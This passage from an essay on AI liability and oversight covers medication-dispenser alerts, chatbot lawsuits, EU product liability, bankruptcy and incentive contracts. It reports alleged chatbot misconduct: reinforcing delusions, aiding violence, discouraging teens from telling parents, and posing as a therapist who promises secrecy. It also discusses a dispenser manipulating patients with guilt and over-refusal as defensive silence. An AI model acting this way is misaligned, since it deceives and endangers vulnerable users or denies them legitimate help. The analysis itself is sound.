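More nurses won't help if they can't do anything about what they hear. To be a real overseer, she needs:

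- the authority to book a medication review, arrange a home visit and switch off a dispenser that is misbehaving
- a response time for each type of alert, such as two hours for a drug that is dangerous to miss and two working days for a blood-pressure tablet
- a colleague who automatically receives any alert she hasn't opened by then, including at weekends
- a way to report that she has too many alerts, which obliges managers to add staff or send fewer

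Whenever an alert goes unanswered, the hospital should also record how many alerts were waiting at the time. Otherwise an investigator who looks only at the woman's file will see a single ignored message and blame whoever ignored it.

Under the EU AI Act, organisations that use high-risk AI systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But lawmakers have postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

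### Lawsuits over chatbots

No court has yet decided a case like the woman's, so the closest guide is lawsuits over chatbots. Families in those lawsuits have mostly sued for negligence and for product liability, which depends on whether the product was defective. American courts have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of Megan Garcia's case against the companion service Character.AI go ahead. Garcia's 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of talking to the company's chatbots. The judge allowed product liability claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas its characters expressed. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design had caused his death.

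The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after he, too, died by suicide. OpenAI replied that his death resulted from his misuse of ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI was making a legal version of the argument that nobody can answer for another person's choice. The referrals are evidence of effort, but what ChatGPT told him the rest of the time matters just as much. A company that offers its product to teenagers also has to expect some of them to be in crisis, so it can't treat their vulnerability as unforeseeable misuse.

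On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They claim that the company designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and helping people plan violence (Platformer, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Arizona also claims that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have told the chatbot (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). If that is right, ChatGPT has been undermining the parental alerts described earlier.

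These are consumer protection cases, so a state can generally win by showing that a company misled the public about its product's safety, without proving that the deception killed a particular person. However, penalties usually go to the state rather than to families. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want damages and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT as well as penalties. Some also want limits on self-improving AI models, which have little to do with misleading advertising.

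OpenAI answers that it has built age-specific protections that many competitors lack, that no system can be perfect, and that policies should cover the whole industry. The last point has some merit, because a teenager can easily move to a chatbot with fewer safeguards, but it isn't a defence to the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards.

The states may get a large settlement anyway. Levy reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by nearly every state. But only eight states have joined this round against OpenAI. Florida had already sued in June, and British Columbia sued in September, seven months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

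### Should companies have a duty of care?

A legislature could settle whether chatbot companies owe a duty of care by writing one into law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) proposes that the US Congress require chatbot developers and deployers to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to children. Companies would have to test their products for such harm and publish the results. The group argues that voluntary promises are too easy to abandon, noting that large AI companies had kept only about half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

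This would be a duty of effort. It would suit systems that depend on other people's choices better than a rule holding the company liable for every bad outcome, and courts could use the published tests to judge the company's effort.

Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation have strongly opposed similar proposals for social media. They argue that companies facing a vague duty will protect themselves by blocking lawful conversations, so a chatbot may refuse to talk to a gay teenager or one with suicidal thoughts. Free speech law may also prevent Congress from regulating what a chatbot tells people. Smaller companies object that large ones can afford the testing more easily.

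Defensive silence is a serious danger because a chatbot that ends every difficult conversation would look careful on paper. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by naming specific failures in the statute, such as giving a child instructions for self-harm, and by requiring tests to count unnecessary refusals as failures too.

Members of the European Parliament had a similar argument in October 2026. The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, and socialists and Greens want it back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak, who compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes. The centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

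Kokalari's reply is incomplete because the AI Act regulates how companies behave but doesn't compensate the people they injure. The withdrawn directive would have made it easier for injured people to prove that somebody's negligence in developing or using AI had harmed them. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent accidents have also raised the question of who is responsible when a system causes harm during testing, before anyone sells it. That matters because the EU's other new liability law mainly covers products that companies have already put on the market or into use.

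### The new EU rules on defective products

That other law is the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It covers products that companies first sell or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into their own law. Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules. Two identical dispensers could therefore come under different rules if the manufacturer supplied one in November 2026 and the other in January 2027.

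The directive settles the dispute about software by defining it as a product, except for free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A manufacturer is liable if its product is defective and causes death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or certain damage to property or data. The injured person doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A patient's brief feeling of guilt wouldn't count as psychological harm, but depression that a doctor could diagnose might.

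A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the company presented it, whether it keeps learning after sale, and the needs of the people it is meant for, such as older patients who are hard of hearing. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to prevent it.

That last factor makes the wording of an advertisement important. A patient's refusal isn't a failure of the product if the manufacturer says only that its dispenser reminds patients and reports missed doses. But if the manufacturer says the dispenser makes sure patients take their tablets, the family can argue that it failed every morning for a month. The argument might fail, because purpose is only one of several factors, but a sensible manufacturer would avoid making that promise.

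Several other rules would change how the woman's case turned out:

- The manufacturer can't reduce what it owes because somebody else also failed. If the dispenser lied to her and the nurse then ignored an alert, the family can claim the full €200,000 from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law.
- A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was at fault. The manufacturer might call her refusal a fault, but that would be a poor argument if its own software had misinformed her.
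- If the family has a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, unless the manufacturer can prove otherwise.
- Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect, or its link to her death, is likely. The manufacturer then has to disprove it.
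- The manufacturer can't use a contract to escape liability to injured people, so a clause in the hospital's terms of use wouldn't bind the family.

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. The defence would be hard to use for a dispenser trained on compliance, given the published experiments described earlier.

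The hospital neither makes nor sells the dispenser, so it is mostly outside the directive, and the family would have to sue it for negligence under national law. But anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service becomes liable as a manufacturer. This could apply to the hospital if it retrained the software on its own patients' adherence data in a way that created a new risk.

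### When the liable company can't pay

Even a family with a strong legal case can collect damages only if the defendant has money. Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Families had sued it over teenagers who died by suicide or harmed themselves, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company, which blamed high development costs, owed more than $50 million and had an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

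If that bid had been the only money available, creditors would have received at most 40 cents for each dollar owed. People with injury claims could have expected less, because secured lenders and bankruptcy costs are generally paid first. In early December, Character.AI announced a higher winning bid of more than $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026).

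Bankruptcy can also separate a company's assets from the claims against it. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company wants to sell or license substantially everything "free and clear" of claims, so buyers wouldn't inherit the lawsuits. *Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits* (Park, 2026) cites a Wired report that Disney had asked the company to file for bankruptcy for this reason.

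A reasonable argument for such sales is that buyers pay more for assets that come without lawsuits, and the extra money goes to the creditors, including injured families. But this helps those families only if enough of the money reaches them. Meanwhile, the technology can remain in use under new owners, as Americans for Responsible Innovation expects.

Character.AI may not have had the right to sell some of its assets, including users' private conversations. The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia intervened. Their court filing describes a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist and promised a tester that anything she shared would stay between them. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) argued that the court should pause the sale until it knew whether the company had collected the data lawfully. Character.AI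 has since said that the buyer won't receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

Bankruptcy also weakens the incentive to be careful, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a company worth $50 million has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million of harm, and could halve that chance by spending $1 million. The precaution would prevent $2.5 million of expected harm. But the company can't lose more than the $50 million it has, so the precaution would save it only $250,000 in expected losses, and a company that cared only about its own finances would not spend the $1 million.

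Compulsory insurance would largely correct this. An insurer covering the full $500 million would charge about $5 million a year plus its costs, and could take $2.5 million off the premium if the company took the precaution. But insurers have few past claims to base their prices on, and they usually won't cover harm a company causes deliberately.

Under the EU directive, if the manufacturer is outside the EU, the family can also claim from the importer, and sometimes from the company that stored and shipped the product. If all the liable companies are insolvent, member states can choose whether to compensate victims through a special scheme.

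A hospital can better protect its own patients by asking the manufacturer for proof of insurance before it buys, including cover for claims that arrive after the manufacturer has closed. It also needs a plan for keeping the dispensers working if the manufacturer goes bankrupt. If they depend on the manufacturer's servers, the reminders and alerts could stop suddenly while 400 patients still rely on them.

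### How much pay should depend on results

Insurance and liability determine who pays when something goes wrong, but the hospital also has to decide how to pay the manufacturer for normal service. It could pay a flat fee or pay for each tablet taken. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, because one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) whose effort it can't fully observe. The formula below comes from a 1987 model of this problem by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom.

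Let *e* be the company's effort. The result is *ke* plus luck, where *k* is how much each unit of effort improves the result and σ² is the variance of the luck. Effort costs the company ½*ce*², so a larger *c* makes extra effort more expensive. The hospital pays a fixed fee plus a share *b* of the value of the result. Bearing the risk costs the company the equivalent of ½*rb*²σ², where *r* measures its risk aversion.

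The best share follows in three steps.

1. Another unit of effort earns the company *bk* and costs it *ce*, so it works until the two are equal, at *e* = *bk*/*c*.
2. The total value of the arrangement is the result minus the costs of effort and risk, or *ke* − ½*ce*² − ½*rb*²σ². The fixed fee drops out because it only moves money from one party to the other. Substituting the effort from step 1 gives *bk*²/*c* − *b*²*k*²/2*c* − ½*rb*²σ².
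3. This is largest when *k*²/*c* − *bk*²/*c* − *rb*σ² = 0, which gives

b = k² / (k² + rcσ²)

Suppose that *rcσ²* = 1. A courier whose effort largely determines the result might have *k* = 1, which makes the best share 0.50. A dispenser whose patients make the final decision might have *k* = 0.2, which makes the best share 0.04/1.04, or about 0.04. Linking more of the dispenser's pay to results would mostly reward or punish it for luck, and it would charge a higher fee to accept that risk.

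The company serves many patients, which weakens this result. If the hospital bases payment on the average result of 25 patients whose luck is independent, the variance falls to one twenty-fifth. As long as one design serves them all at the same cost, *rcσ²* falls to 1 and the best share rises back to 0.50. With 1,000 patients, it would be almost 0.98. Some luck, such as a drug shortage, affects all patients at once, but the hospital can remove much of it by comparing its patients with similar ones who have no dispenser.

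So a company's weak influence over each patient is not, by itself, a good reason to avoid paying for results. The more serious objection is that *k* measures influence of every kind, so the formula would give a stronger incentive to a company that was better at frightening people. If guilt trips doubled the dispenser's effect on patients from 0.2 to 0.4, the recommended share would rise from 0.04 to about 0.14.

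In the earlier figures, 1,000 patients take 600 tablets a day with an honest message and 720 with a guilt-inducing one. At €1 a tablet, the guilt-inducing message earns the company an extra €43,800 a year, compared with €1,752 at 4 cents a tablet. At the higher rate, the company may train its software on adherence, with the effects described earlier, even if nobody there ever decides to manipulate anyone.

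Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a job includes one task that is easy to measure and another that isn't, strong rewards for the first draw effort away from the second. Because adherence is easier to measure than honesty, the hospital should keep the share of payment that depends on results low, even if the company could bear the risk. It can also pay for things it can check, such as accurate messages in a random sample, alerts that arrive on time and refusals that the dispenser recorded correctly. Independent auditors should choose the sample, and the contract should let the hospital withhold the whole bonus if they find manipulation.

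*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work poorly on AI agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. Here, though, the hospital's incentives apply to the manufacturer, which does respond to money. Monitoring is weaker, because a contract can penalise only the manipulation that somebody finds.

### Tutoring contracts that also bind the school

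Some US school districts already pay tutoring companies partly by results. Under the outcomes-based contracts that the Southern Education Foundation promotes, typically 40% or more of the fee depends on how much pupils learn. Each side takes responsibility for what it can influence. The district, for example, agrees to get pupils to their sessions, because schools have some power to make them attend and the company has none.

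The school's part matters because attendance affects the company's pay. In a hypothetical contract, the company earns a bonus of $80 for each pupil who reaches a target. Half of the pupils who attend at least 24 of 30 sessions reach it, compared with a fifth of those who attend fewer. If all 100 pupils attend at least 24 sessions, 50 succeed and the company earns $4,000. If the school lets 40 of them attend fewer, only 38 succeed and the company earns $3,040, even though its teaching was just as good.

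The contract could require the school to pay $40 for every pupil who misses too many sessions, whatever that pupil's result. That is the bonus the company could have expected on average. The company then earns $2,400 for the 30 successes among regular attenders and $1,600 for the 40 absentees, which brings it back to $4,000. The school now loses money by letting pupils skip sessions.

Under this clause, the company does better financially when a pupil with little chance of reaching the target is absent. It might therefore schedule his sessions at awkward times or make little effort to keep him interested. To prevent this, the school should keep the attendance register itself and shouldn't pay for absences that the company caused. Larger bonuses for pupils who start further behind would also help.

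In the Tennessee trial of Khanmigo, the school got pupils to their practice sessions, but most pupils rarely wrote to the tutor. A contract for an AI tutor could therefore make the school responsible for getting pupils to open the program and the company responsible for giving them a reason to use it. The final payment should depend on a test that pupils take without AI.
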